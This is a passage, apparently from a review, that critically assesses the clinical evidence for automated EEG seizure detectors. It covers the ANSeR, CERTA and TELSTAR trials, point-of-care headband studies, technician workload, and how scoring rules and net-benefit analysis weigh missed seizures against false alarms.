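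EEG readers may be less inclined than the mammography readers to accept false marks. The mammography readers first saw ten correct suggestions, and most later ones were also correct. Bhagubai and colleagues' readers saw dozens of false marks for every true one and rejected many true marks as well. The greater danger may be that readers skip unmarked EEG. Many of the radiologists assumed the software's makers had tuned it for high sensitivity and worried little about what it might miss. The Epitel comparison had the right design to test this risk in EEG, but its detector missed too few of the 24 seizures to give a reliable answer.

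### Technicians who remove the false marks

A doctor may also read quickly because someone else has already checked the software's marks. *Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)* (McWilliam, Viana and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a UK trial in which 33 adults with epilepsy record EEG for six months from an implant under the skin. Software marks possible seizures, and technicians remove the marks they suspect are false. The treating doctor then receives the remaining marks and a weekly summary.

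The reading time in such an arrangement is:

total time = all marks × technician's time per mark + remaining marks × doctor's time per mark

In an earlier test on nine people, the software had a sensitivity of 89% and made 5.5 false marks a day. At that rate, six months of continuous recording would produce about 1,000 false marks per participant, or 33,000 in the whole trial. If a technician spent 11 seconds on each, the work would take about 100 hours. Measuring only the doctor's time would leave out this work, and a hospital that bought the system without hiring technicians would have to give it to someone else.

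Long studies need such help even with a better detector. The software used in *Real‐world epilepsy monitoring with ultra‐long‐term subcutaneous electroencephalography* had made 2.4 false marks a day in an earlier group. At that rate, the study's two reviewers would have to reject about 1,100 false marks per patient over 15 months.

The REAL-ASE doctors will also rate the accuracy of "the AI-driven algorithm" against their own quick review. Technicians will already have removed many of the algorithm's errors, so a high rating would partly reflect the technicians' work. Technicians may also remove some correct marks, and a doctor who relies on the cleaned-up record won't see those seizures. The research team will separately review the raw EEG to count each participant's seizures, so it could work out how many correct marks the technicians removed.

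## Does a detector change treatment or outcomes?

Better EEG reading helps patients only if somebody acts on it, and tests on stored recordings can't show whether anyone would. One randomised trial used a detector at newborns' bedsides and compared the seizures staff noticed and the drugs they gave with and without it. The best evidence on survival and recovery comes from trials that tested, without a detector, whether patients do better when doctors find or treat more seizures.

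### The ANSeR trial

In *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition*, Pavel, Rennie and colleagues (2020) tested ANSeR, a version of the newborn detector that Temko and colleagues described. They randomised 264 newborns in eight intensive care units in Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK, and analysed 258 of them. All had suspected seizures or a high risk of them, and all had continuous EEG monitoring. For 128 babies, a laptop also showed a live trace of seizure probability and sounded an alarm when the probability passed 0.5. The other 130 had EEG alone. Staff learned to use the software but were given no rules on when to treat.

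Staff knew which babies had the detector. Each hour, they recorded on a form whether they had recognised a seizure. Two experts who didn't know which group each baby was in later marked seizures on the whole EEG, and a seizure counted only if their marks overlapped for at least 30 seconds. Any hour with such a seizure was a seizure hour, and it counted as recognised if staff recorded a seizure on the form for that hour, or gave an antiseizure drug in that hour or the next.

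| | With ANSeR | Without ANSeR | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies with seizures whom staff recognised | 26 of 32 (81.3%) | 34 of 38 (89.5%) | −8.2 (−25.0 to 7.7) |
| Babies without seizures whom staff correctly cleared | 81 of 96 (84.4%) | 82 of 92 (89.1%) | −4.8 (−14.1 to 4.6) |
| Seizure hours that staff recognised | 177 of 268 (66.0%) | 177 of 391 (45.3%) | 20.8 (3.6 to 37.1) |
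| Marked hours that had no seizure | 97 of 247 (39.3%) | 80 of 214 (37.4%) | 1.9 (−14.0 to 18.6) |

With ANSeR, staff recognised many more of the hours that contained seizures, and about the same share of their marks were wrong. They were no better at identifying which babies had seizures. Their results on that measure were slightly worse with ANSeR, but chance could easily explain the difference.

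Pavel and colleagues designed the trial to detect a gain of 25 points. The observed gain in seizure hours was smaller, but its interval excludes zero and includes 25, so the trial supports some improvement without establishing whether it is trivial or large. The target and the result also aren't quite comparable. The sample-size calculation used the average sensitivity per baby, while the reported figure pools all the hours, which gives more weight to babies with many seizure hours.

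### Counting babies or counting hours

Counting babies and counting seizure hours can rank the same teams in opposite orders. If one baby has 12 seizure hours and another has one, a team that recognises one hour in each baby finds 100% of the babies but only 15% of the hours. A team that recognises all 12 hours in the first baby but misses the second finds 50% of the babies and 92% of the hours.

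Staff in the trial were counted as recognising a baby's seizures if they marked just one hour as containing seizures or gave one therapeutic dose of an antiseizure drug, even on the wrong day. By this lenient measure, teams without the detector recognised 89.5% of the babies with seizures, which left little room for improvement. Recognising individual hours is harder, because a baby's seizures can continue without visible signs after a first drug.

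A doctor deciding whether to look for a brain injury or give a first dose of an antiseizure drug needs to know whether the baby has had any seizures. The hourly figure matters more afterwards, when the doctor is deciding whether the drug worked and whether to give another. The trial therefore gives better support for using ANSeR to follow known seizures than for using it to find affected babies.

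Part of the hourly gain may also come from better record-keeping. Pavel and colleagues point out that on a busy unit, a missing entry doesn't prove that staff missed the seizure. An alarm might remind a nurse to record a seizure that the team would have noticed anyway. Counting a drug dose as evidence that staff recognized a seizure reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because staff don't treat every seizure.

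Staff in the ANSeR group missed six babies with seizures, all with 40 minutes or less of seizure in total. For four of them, the alarm apparently sounded, but staff neither marked a seizure nor gave a therapeutic dose. The alarm never sounded for the other two, whose seizures were faint and confined to a small area. This fits *In-depth performance analysis of an EEG based neonatal seizure detection algorithm* (Mathieson, Rennie and colleagues, 2016), which tested an earlier version on recordings from 20 newborns and found that it was more likely to miss seizures that were short, faint, irregular or limited to few channels.

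### The larger gain at weekends

After the trial, Pavel and colleagues compared weekdays with weekends. On weekdays, staff recognised 63.5% of seizure hours with ANSeR and 46.8% without it, a gain of 16.6 points. At weekends the figures were 73.2% and 36.7%, a gain of 36.6 points. The difference between the two gains had a p-value of 0.038.

The ANSeR investigators suggest that the software helps more at weekends because EEG specialists are scarcer then, and that units with less EEG experience might also benefit more. All eight hospitals routinely used a simplified EEG display, and some were also familiar with full EEG. Testing ANSeR in less experienced units is plausible, but the evidence supporting it is weak. Only 13 babies with ANSeR and ten without it had weekend seizures, and the confidence interval for the weekend gain runs from 4.4 to 64.3 points. Specialists are presumably scarce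 at night too, yet the gain was 18.9 points on night shifts and 22.9 on day shifts. A shortage of specialists also doesn't explain why teams with ANSeR did better at weekends than on weekdays.

### Drugs for babies without seizures

The trial counted a drug as inappropriate if the experts had confirmed no seizure in the hour when staff gave it or in the hour before. These are the results:

| | With ANSeR | Without ANSeR | Difference in points (95% interval) |
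|---|---|---|---|
| Babies with seizures who got an inappropriate drug | 12 of 32 (37.5%) | 12 of 38 (31.6%) | 5.9 (−14.0 to 26.3) |
| Babies without seizures who got an inappropriate drug | 10 of 96 (10.4%) | 4 of 92 (4.3%) | 6.1 (−0.3 to 13.5) |

The abstract gives only the first row. The second row is more worrying because these babies had no confirmed seizures, yet the share who received a drug was more than twice as high when the detector was running. If the difference is real, monitoring with ANSeR leads to one extra baby getting an unnecessary drug for about every 16 monitored babies without seizures.

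The data don't firmly support Pavel and colleagues' conclusion that the algorithm is safe and did not lead to unnecessary medication. The interval just includes zero, so chance may explain the difference, but it also includes 13.5 extra babies per 100. A difference that isn't statistically significant can still be large enough to matter, especially when the groups contain only ten and four cases.

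A claim of safety would require the whole interval to lie below a limit set in advance. ANSeR would fail with a limit of five extra treated babies per 100. If the detector caused no extra treatment and about 7% of babies without seizures got a drug in both groups, a trial would need roughly 400 such babies per group to have an 80% chance of passing, and ANSeR had fewer than 100 per group.

Some details make the result less alarming. The experts counted only seizures lasting at least 30 seconds, so a few of the "inappropriate" doses may have been responses to real but shorter seizures. Among babies who did have seizures, staff gave 15 inappropriate doses with ANSeR and 17 without it. Including babies without seizures, the totals were 26 and 21, a small difference between groups of almost equal size.

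Unnecessary doses still carry risks. Phenobarbital, the usual first drug, sedates babies and suppresses their breathing. *Acute symptomatic seizures in newborns* cites experimental work indicating that it may also harm developing nerve cells.

The safety result applies only to the threshold used in the trial, 0.5. In earlier tests on stored recordings, the detector found 52.6% of seizures at that threshold, with 0.04 false alarms an hour, or about one a day. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raised sensitivity to 75.0% and false alarms to 0.36 an hour, or nearly nine a day. Pavel and colleagues chose the higher threshold because they feared that staff would lose confidence in the software or silence it. A hospital that used 0.3 might recognise more seizures, but it couldn't rely on this trial to predict the effect on drug use.

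The trial also provides little evidence about whether recognition improved treatment. Among babies with seizures, the median total seizure time was 32.3 minutes with ANSeR and 46.8 minutes without it. The confidence interval for the difference ranges from 37.8 minutes less with ANSeR to 15.9 minutes more. The paper doesn't compare how soon the two groups received their first drug, or how the children later developed.

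A smaller trial couldn't isolate the detector's effect. In 2009, Lawrence and colleagues randomised 40 newborns at one centre and, for one group, hid both the simplified EEG and the detector's output from staff. Staff recognised seizures in seven babies with the display and five without it. Even a clear difference might have come from seeing the EEG rather than from the detector.

### Does finding more seizures save lives?

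In intensive care, doctors can find more seizures by recording for longer. Two large US studies of hospital records suggested that this saves lives. In one, 25% of patients with continuous EEG died in hospital, compared with 39% of those with only short recordings. But doctors chose which patients got continuous EEG, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

*Continuous vs Routine Electroencephalogram in Critically Ill Adults With Altered Consciousness* (Rossetti, Schindler and colleagues, 2020) reports CERTA, a randomised trial at four Swiss hospitals. The trial compared 30 to 48 hours of continuous EEG with two recordings of 20 to 30 minutes in patients with impaired consciousness but no recent seizures.

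| | Continuous EEG | Two short EEGs |
|---|---|---|
| Seizures or status epilepticus found | 29 of 185 (15.7%) | 8 of 183 (4.4%) |
| Antiseizure drugs changed because of the EEG | 39 of 185 (21.1%) | 21 of 183 (11.5%) |
| Died within six months | 89 of 182 (48.9%) | 88 of 182 (48.4%) |

Continuous EEG more than tripled the number of patients with detected seizures and nearly doubled the number whose drugs were changed, but mortality was almost identical (relative risk 1.01, confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). Among survivors, disability worsened more in the continuous EEG group, by about 0.65 points on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). That difference may be due to chance, since a second recovery scale showed none.

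CERTA had little hope of showing that finding seizures saves lives. Rossetti and colleagues took their target, a 14-point fall in mortality, from the study of hospital records. But continuous EEG found seizures in only 11.3 more patients per 100. If about half of these would have died, as in the trial overall, saving every one of them would have lowered mortality by only five or six points. A more realistic estimate comes from:

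fall in mortality = extra share of patients found × fall in mortality among them

If treatment cut the risk of death among the extra patients by ten percentage points, overall mortality would fall by about 1.1 points (0.113 × 0.10). A trial would need around 60,000 patients to detect that difference with the usual 80% power. Continuous EEG could also help in other ways, such as showing doctors when to stop a drug, but CERTA found no sign of a large benefit from any of them.

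The CERTA trial is only indirect evidence about detectors. Experts read the EEG in both groups and reported to the ward two or three times a day. A working detector could alert staff between those reports, but the trial didn't test whether earlier alerts help. It also excluded patients with recent seizures, who are more likely to have further ones.

In some groups of patients, a detector would have few or no seizures to find. *Continuous Versus Routine EEG in Critically Ill Patients Without Primary Neurologic Condition* (Lepeu, Novy and colleagues, 2026) looked at the 76 CERTA patients whose confusion or coma came from causes such as sepsis or metabolic problems. Doctors had requested an EEG for suspected seizures in 95% of them, but neither continuous EEG nor short recordings found any. In a group like this, every seizure alarm would be false. Mortality was 41% with continuous EEG and 38%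 with short recordings, but because no seizures were detected, the comparison can't show whether finding them helps.

A second trial, *Efficacy of delivery of care with Tele-continuous EEG in critically ill patients* (2025), included patients with recent seizures. Specialists remotely read EEGs lasting either 24 to 72 hours or 30 minutes from eight regional hospitals in Thailand. They found nonconvulsive seizures or status epilepticus in 28 of 128 patients (21.9%) with long recordings and 18 of 126 (14.3%) with short ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Mortality and disability over the following year were similar in the two groups.

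The pandemic limited recruitment to 254 of the planned 648 patients. Another problem was that 43 patients in the short group went on to continuous EEG because the first half hour of their recording looked suspicious, so in practice the trial compared long recordings for everyone with a short screening test and longer recordings for those who seemed to need them. That makes screening first look reasonable where specialists are scarce, but it weakens the trial as a test of whether finding more seizures improves recovery.

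### Does treating the EEG pattern help?

Finding more seizures can't help much if the available treatments don't work. TELSTAR avoided the dilution in CERTA by enrolling only patients whose EEG already showed an abnormal pattern. *One-Year Review in Cardiac Arrest* describes the trial's 172 patients as being in a coma after cardiac arrest, with rhythmic or periodic EEG patterns, some of which may reflect seizures. One group received standard care, and the other also received antiseizure and sedative drugs in increasing steps to suppress the pattern for at least 48 hours.

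*Nonconvulsive and Electrographic Status Epilepticus in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*, a systematic review, gives the results:

| | Treatment of the EEG pattern | Standard care alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern suppressed for at least 48 hours | 49 of 88 (55.7%) | 2 of 83 (2.4%) |
| Poor neurological outcome | 79 of 88 (89.8%) | 77 of 84 (91.7%) |
| Died | 70 of 88 (79.5%) | 69 of 84 (82.1%) |

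In TELSTAR, the drugs had a large effect on the EEG but little or no effect on recovery. With groups of this size, the true effect could still be anywhere from about 11 fewer poor outcomes per 100 patients to 7 more. The same review describes an observational study of 274 patients in which those whose status epilepticus stopped were more likely to recover well. Given TELSTAR's results, this link is weak evidence that treatment helps. Seizures may stop more easily in patients with less brain damage, who would have recovered better anyway.

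The result may not apply to every pattern. *Features, Outcome, and Treatment of Postanoxic Status Epilepticus* reports that treated patients did better in the subgroups whose EEG met the formal criteria for status epilepticus, but those subgroups were too small to support a firm conclusion. According to *Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns and Seizures in Hypoxic–Ischemic Encephalopathy*, patients are more likely to recover when seizures arise from an otherwise continuous EEG of normal strength. When the background is nearly flat, the damage is usually severe and irreversible, and aggressive treatment won't improve the outcome.

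Many of a detector's alerts on the ictal–interictal continuum may be for patterns like those in TELSTAR, for which aggressive treatment has no proven benefit. An alert that also described the background EEG could help doctors choose whom to treat. TELSTAR doesn't show whether aggressive treatment helps patients with a stroke, an infection or known epilepsy, whose brains may be far less damaged.

For newborns, the closest trials compare treating every seizure on the EEG with treating only those that staff can see in the baby. *Acute symptomatic seizures in newborns* summarises a Cochrane review of this comparison in babies whose brains had lacked oxygen or blood. The review found low-certainty evidence that also treating the EEG-only seizures may make little or no difference to seizure burden in hospital, deaths before discharge or later epilepsy. The trial described earlier, which followed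 children to the age of two, found no clear benefit either.

If the extra treatment barely reduced seizure burden, these trials can't show whether reducing it would protect the brain. The drugs may be part of the problem. Phenobarbital works in only about half of newborns, although in one randomised comparison it kept 80% of babies free of seizures for 24 hours, compared with 28% for levetiracetam. A detector paired with a weak drug may therefore show little benefit even if seizures cause harm.

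More time in seizure may worsen outcomes. In newborns with brain injury from lack of oxygen, outcomes were worse when seizures lasted more than 40 minutes in total or more than 13 minutes in any one hour, even after researchers adjusted for the severity of the EEG and for cooling treatment. In the ANSeR trial, the median total was below the 40-minute threshold with the detector (32 minutes) and above it without (47 minutes). But the median for the worst hour was slightly higher with the detector (13.6 minutes against 12.9), and chance could explain both differences.

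### Point-of-care EEG

Point-of-care EEG systems, such as Ceribell's headband, let staff start a recording at the bedside without a technician. In April 2026, Luo and colleagues found no completed randomised trial showing that rapid EEG, with or without AI, improves survival, neurological function or seizure control after discharge. Most studies measure what doctors did, and many of the best-known ones didn't use an AI detector.

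Fratangelo and colleagues describe DECIDE, a study at five US hospitals in which doctors used an EEG headband while waiting for a conventional EEG. Most of the doctors had neurology training but little EEG experience. They listened to the signal as sound for 30 seconds on each side of the head, then looked at the trace for a minute. Among the 164 patients in Luo and colleagues' summary, the doctors changed their planned treatment for 33 (20%). Their sensitivity for seizures rose from 77.8% to 100% and their specificity from 63.9% to 89%, so the extra information probably improved many plans. But the study measured only planned treatment, and the doctors listened for seizures themselves instead of using an automated detector.

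In an emergency department study of 157 patients, doctors had Clarity's output. They stepped up antiseizure treatment in 52% of patients with seizures or similar patterns and 25% of the others. They avoided stepping it up in 27% of patients without such patterns and 2% of those with them. This suggests that doctors act on the EEG. The study can't show that they treated patients better than they would have without the software, because it compared patients with different EEG findings.

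Pooled results from four cohort studies, with 298 patients in total, suggest that point-of-care EEG reduces unnecessary antiseizure treatment by 26 percentage points. The interval runs from 2 to 50 points, and results varied widely between studies. Luo and colleagues note that nobody can separate the effect of AI from the effect of having an EEG sooner. A hospital that already has rapid EEG therefore can't expect the same reduction from adding a detector.

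*Evaluating the Impact of Point-of-Care Electroencephalography on Length of Stay* (Desai, Kalkach-Aparicio and colleagues, 2024) reports the most striking results on recovery. The study used the records of intensive care patients at three US centres to compare 62 who had the headband with 62 who had only conventional EEG, matched on age, level of consciousness, earlier disability, suspected seizures and diagnoses.

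| | Headband | Conventional EEG | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from admission to EEG | 5.9 hours | 25.3 hours | < 0.0001 |
| Median stay in intensive care | 3.9 days | 8.0 days | 0.003 |
| Severe disability or death at discharge | 58% | 76% | 0.047 |
| Died in hospital | 31% | 37% | 0.448 |

Shortening hospital stays by four days would be a surprisingly large effect for a diagnostic test, and part of the difference probably comes from how patients entered the study. A quarter of the conventional group waited at least 96 hours for an EEG, and patients who recovered quickly would have gone home before they could be included that way. The study also required at least four hours of conventional recording but only one hour with the headband, which may have excluded more conventional-EEG patients whose doctors soon ruled out seizures.

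Desai and colleagues tested for the first problem by matching only patients who had an EEG within 24 hours of admission. The headband group still had shorter stays (3.0 days versus 6.3), but only 28 pairs remained. The hospitals also used the headband largely for quick triage in the emergency department and outside working hours. Matching on a few recorded facts can't remove every difference between those patients and the rest.

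The result for disability is less stable. Before matching, 67% of the headband group and 76% of the conventional group had a poor outcome, a difference that could be due to chance. A separate analysis adjusting for patients' characteristics gave an odds ratio of 0.52, with an interval from 0.25 to 1.01.

Earlier treatment of seizures is also unlikely to explain the whole difference in length of stay. Patients without seizures or similar patterns also tended to leave intensive care sooner with the headband, after 4.0 days instead of 6.7, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. An early EEG may have helped doctors rule out seizures sooner, or these patients may simply have been less ill. Luo and colleagues point out that the study didn't use AI-based seizure detection, so it isn't evidence for an AI detector.

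## Can missed seizures and false alarms be put on one scale?

Trials haven't yet shown whether detectors help patients recover, so a hospital choosing between two detectors has to weigh the seizures each one finds against the false alarms it raises. Every score that combines seizures found and false alarms contains an exchange rate, which is the number of false alarms that cancel out one more seizure found. This rate is rarely explicit, but anyone can work it out from the formula.

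### The exchange rate inside a score

Accuracy gives missed seizure windows and false alarms equal weight, so it stays the same if a detector finds one more seizure window and wrongly marks one more non-seizure window.

The rate for F1 is less obvious. Misses and false alarms have equal weights in its formula, but each miss also takes away a true detection, so on a recording with a fixed number of seizures a miss costs more than a false alarm:

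F1 = 2 × seizures found / (seizures found + false alarms + all seizures)

Suppose a recording contains 100 seizures, and a detector finds 40 of them and raises 60 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.40. If a lower threshold added one true detection and four false alarms, F1 would still be 0.40. In general, F1 stays the same when each additional detection comes with 2/F1 − 1 additional false alarms, which is 4 for this detector but only 1.5 for one with an F1 of 0.80. A better detector can therefore add fewer false alarms per additional seizure found before its F1 falls, even though a missed seizure does the patient just as much harm.

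In the 2020 Neureka challenge, Shah and colleagues scored each detector by its sensitivity, minus 2.5 points for each false alarm per day and up to 7.5 points for the number of channels it used. Using all 19 channels therefore lowered a detector's score as much as three false alarms a day.

A point of sensitivity represents more seizures where seizures are common, so the same weight can imply very different exchange rates:

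false alarms that cancel out one seizure = 100 / (2.5 × seizures per day)

| Recordings | Seizures per day | False alarms that cancel out one seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Neureka development set | 95 | 0.4 |
| SzCORE challenge | 2.2 | 18 |
| Ward where seizures are rarer (invented) | 0.1 | 400 |

The development set, which the teams could use to tune their detectors, had 673 seizures in 7.1 days of recording, and the test set was very similar. On those recordings, one false alarm outweighed two fully detected seizures, which helps explain why an entry with a sensitivity of 11% could win.

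### Two SzCORE entries that tie

In the SzCORE challenge, the winner had a sensitivity of 37% with 1.34 false alarms a day, and DeepSOZ-HEM had 58% with 14. If each daily false alarm costs c points of sensitivity, and both detectors use the same number of channels, they tie when:

37 − 1.34c = 58 − 14c

This gives c = 21/12.66, or about 1.7 points. With Neureka's weight of 2.5, the winner leads by 33.7 to 23.0 before the deduction for channels. With a weight of 1, DeepSOZ-HEM leads by 44.0 to 35.7. These scores are only illustrative, because Neureka gave partial credit for partly detected seizures, while SzCORE gives full credit for any overlap.

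The break-even weight is easier to judge as a workload. At 2.2 seizures a day, DeepSOZ-HEM would find about one more seizure per patient every two days, with about 28 more false alarms for each extra seizure. A neurologist reviewing stored EEG at 11 seconds per mark would spend about five minutes on those 28 alarms. A nurse who needs five minutes per alarm would spend two hours and 20 minutes. The neurologist would probably prefer DeepSOZ-HEM, but many wards would prefer the winner.

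### From a doctor's threshold to net benefit

Instead of choosing a weight directly, a hospital can derive it from a decision that doctors already make. Let p be the lowest probability of a seizure at which a doctor would act, for instance by giving a drug. Let B be the benefit of acting on a patient who has the condition, and H the harm of acting on one who doesn't. At the threshold, the expected benefit and harm are equal:

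p × B = (1 − p) × H, so H/B = p / (1 − p)

Acting on every positive result produces a total benefit of TP × B and a total harm of FP × H. Subtracting the harm from the benefit, then dividing by B and by the number of patients n, gives the net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed calculating net benefit over a range of thresholds. The resulting graph, called a decision curve, also shows the net benefit of acting on everyone and the net benefit of acting on no one, the second of which is always zero. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

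Few doctors think in threshold probabilities. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, suggest asking how many patients a doctor would be willing to test to find one true case. An answer of ten means a threshold of 10% and a weight of 1/9 for each false positive. For the SzCORE patients, Neureka's weight equates one seizure with 18 false alarms, which converts to a threshold of about 5%.

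*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compares 32 measures and recommends net benefit with a decision curve, alongside AUC and a check of whether predicted probabilities match observed outcomes. It finds accuracy and F1 improper for most clinical thresholds, so a model with wrong probabilities can score better than one with correct ones.

### Should staff act on a 90% alert?

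In the 665-recording study of Clarity, the 90% alert went off for 19 of 20 patients with status epilepticus and for 17 others. Suppose a doctor would call an EEG reader at a 10% probability of status epilepticus, but would need a 60% probability to give a risky drug without an expert reading. These thresholds are assumptions, since the study didn't collect any from doctors.

| Threshold p | Act on the alert | Act on everyone | Act on no one |
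|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.026 | −0.078 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.018 | −0.386 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.010 | −1.425 | 0 |

At a 10% threshold, the net benefit is 19/665 − (17/665 × 1/9) = 0.026. This is as good as finding 26 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alerts, when a perfect detector would find 30. Calling a reader for every patient would be worse than never calling one. At a 60% threshold, each false alert counts 1.5 times as much as a true one, and acting on the alert is worse than doing nothing. The alert can therefore justify calling a reader, but not giving a risky drug before anyone has read the EEG.

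The alert is better than both alternatives at any threshold between 0.16% and 53%. The upper limit is the alert's precision, because a doctor who wants more certainty than that shouldn't act on the alert alone. The lower limit is the share of patients without an alert who had status epilepticus, one in 629. The previous version of the software had a precision of 32%, so the update made the alert useful to doctors with thresholds between 32% and 53%.

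With only 36 alerts, the true precision could be between about 37% and 68%, so this study alone can't show whether it reaches 60%. The larger company study measured a precision of 39%, which makes treating patients on the alert alone look less justified.

The result also depends on how common the condition is. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives a form of the equation that a hospital can use with its own rate:

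net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × p/(1 − p)

If 1% of a hospital's monitored patients had status epilepticus instead of 3%, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the net benefit at a 10% threshold would fall to 0.007. Using the alert would be better than taking no action only for doctors with thresholds below 27%.

Net benefit can also help a hospital choose a cutoff. In the Yale study that Practical Neurology reported, lowering the cutoff from 90% to 10% found three more definite cases and flagged 42 more patients without definite status epilepticus. The lower cutoff is better if a doctor would call a reader for more than 15 patients to find one case. If the doctor would call a reader for at most 10 patients to find one case (a 10% threshold), the 90% cutoff is better, but its net benefit is only 0.010 because it found only three of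 the seven cases.

The result depends even more on what counts as a true case. An EEG reader may also want to see shorter seizures and highly epileptiform patterns. If these count, 165 of the 665 recordings were positive, and the alert found 35 of them with one false alert. At a 10% threshold, the alert has a net benefit of 0.052, compared with 0.165 for calling a reader for everyone. Kamousi and colleagues also report how many recordings had any seizure burden above zero, and calling a reader only for those patients has a net benefit of 0.143. A doctor might reasonably set a higher threshold for these patterns than for status epilepticus, since missing one is usually less serious. Calling for everyone is the best of these options only at thresholds below 13%.

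These figures leave out the burden of recording the EEG. Vickers and colleagues account for this by asking how many tests a doctor would do to find one case if the test were perfect. If a doctor would fit 100 headbands, the test harm is 1/100, and the net benefit at a 10% threshold falls from 0.026 to 0.016. If the doctor would fit fewer than 39, the harm of fitting the headband exceeds the benefit of the alert, although staff may have other reasons to record an EEG.

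### Different accuracy for different uses

Goldenholz, Karoly and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum clinical utility standards for wearable seizure detectors*, used simulated patients to test how accurate a wearable or implanted device has to be. Their software generated seizure diaries with clusters, cycles of higher risk and realistic differences between patients. They then added misses and false alarms and compared the consequences in five uses. They assumed that patients report half of their seizures and never report false ones.

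| Use | What the simulation measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | patients needed to detect a drug that prevents 20% of seizures | many combinations of sensitivity and false alarm rate did as well as diaries or better |
| Adjusting drugs in clinic | seizures and drugs taken over ten years | fewer seizures than with diaries at up to one false alarm a day, but more drugs |
| Preventing injury | injuries prevented | matched sensitivity |
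| Preventing sudden death | deaths prevented | matched sensitivity |
| Treating seizure clusters | seizures prevented and rescue drugs taken | depended mainly on sensitivity |

The simulated trials and clinic could tolerate many false alarms because the simulation subtracted the number expected from the device's published rate. This correction works less well when false alarm rates differ between patients. If a device averages one false alarm a day, a doctor subtracts 90 over three months. A patient who has 1.5 a day will appear to have 45 more seizures than they do, and may get an unnecessary drug. Simulated drug trials also became less efficient when false alarm rates varied more. Goldenholz and colleagues therefore want developers to publish how much the rate varies between patients and within the same patient.

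The results for injury and sudden death follow almost directly from the assumptions that every detected seizure led to a successful rescue and that false alarms did no harm. Under those assumptions, only sensitivity could matter. Goldenholz and colleagues acknowledge that users would tolerate only a limited rate of false alarms and that rescue would sometimes fail.

Their risk figures can still be used to estimate the exchange rate that a family would face. Wearables for convulsive seizures have reached sensitivities of 90–96% with 0.2 to 0.7 false alarms a day in the phase 3 studies that *Seizure Detection Devices* summarises. Suppose a device has a sensitivity of 90% and raises 0.5 false alarms a day, or about 183 a year. If every detection prevented the harm, the family would get:

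| Harm | Risk per patient-year without the device | False alarms per harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Injury, higher-risk patients | 2.96 | about 70 |
| Injury, lower-risk patients | 0.048 | about 4,200 |
| Sudden death, with three or more convulsive seizures a year | 0.018 | about 11,000 |

Some families would accept 11,000 false alarms to prevent a death. But each family would experience only 183 a year, with at most a 1.6% annual chance that the device prevented a death. Families who find that many alarms too much may stop using the device and lose any protection it offers.

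### Who decides what a miss is worth?

Net benefit, F1 and accuracy all weigh missed seizures against false alarms, but F1 and accuracy use weights that no doctor chose. Net benefit lets doctors choose the weights, and the most common objection to it is that this choice is subjective. Two doctors can disagree about how many night-time calls are acceptable to catch one case of status epilepticus, and neither is making a mathematical error.

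Vickers and colleagues reply that researchers need only a range of reasonable thresholds. In their example, a urologist wouldn't biopsy a patient whose risk of aggressive cancer is below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. The urologist also can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy if their risk is above 20%. If one strategy is best throughout that range, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice.

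Using a range of reasonable thresholds works well for deciding whether to call an EEG reader after a 90% alert. If the thresholds for status epilepticus run from 2% to 20%, acting on the alert is better across that whole range than calling a reader for every patient or for none. The approach works less well for deciding whether to give a drug. If reasonable thresholds run from 30% to 70%, the better choice changes at 53%, so doctors would need to agree on the harms or get an expert reading before deciding. The threshold would also depend on the drug, since a single dose of a benzodiazepine is less dangerous than an anaesthetic infusion.

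A small difference in net benefit can also be due to chance. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues discuss the argument that doctors should choose the strategy with the better expected result, however uncertain that result is. They add that doctors may reasonably want stronger evidence before they replace an accepted practice. A hospital where an expert now reads every EEG would have good reason to ask for such evidence.

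### Delay, fatigue and patients the detector fails

Net benefit counts a true alert the same whether it comes after one minute or one hour. The hospital can correct for this by setting a time limit and counting only the alerts that meet it as true positives. Suppose five of Clarity's 19 true alerts had come too late to help. They would count as misses, and also as false alerts because staff would still have answered them. The net benefit at a 10% threshold would fall from 0.026 to 0.017. This correction needs a record of when each alert would have sounded, which a two-by-two table doesn't contain. The American Epilepsy Society (2026) lists detection latency as a separate measure alongside sensitivity and false alarm rate.

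Alarm fatigue is harder to include because the formula gives the hundredth false alarm the same weight as the first, although staff may have stopped responding by then. The SzCORE winner detects 37% of seizures and DeepSOZ-HEM detects 58%. If staff answered every alarm from the winner but fewer than 64% of those from DeepSOZ-HEM, they would respond to more seizures with the winner (0.64 × 58% = 37%). How many alarms staff would answer can't be calculated from stored results. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that net benefit assumes doctors act according to their stated thresholds, and suggest also studying what doctors actually do.

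A detector with a good average can also find nothing in some patients. The top five SzCORE entries found nothing in 15 of 65 patients. These failures may be partly predictable. Dan and colleagues found that seizures detected by fewer than a quarter of the algorithms lasted a median of 48 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for those detected by more than three quarters. The net benefit is therefore likely to be lower than the average suggests in a hospital whose patients mostly have short seizures.

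If doctors can identify a group of patients beforehand, they can calculate the detector's net benefit for that group separately. Among the 21 patients monitored after cardiac arrest, an older version of Clarity showed no seizure burden in any of the four who had seizures. Its net benefit for detecting seizures in this group was therefore zero at best, whereas having an expert read every recording would have had a net benefit of 0.10 at a 10% threshold. The group is small, but a hospital that looked only at its overall results would miss the problem. For failures that doctors can't predict, the developer can report the share of patients with seizures in whom the detector found none.

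## What must be shown before a detector is used on patients?

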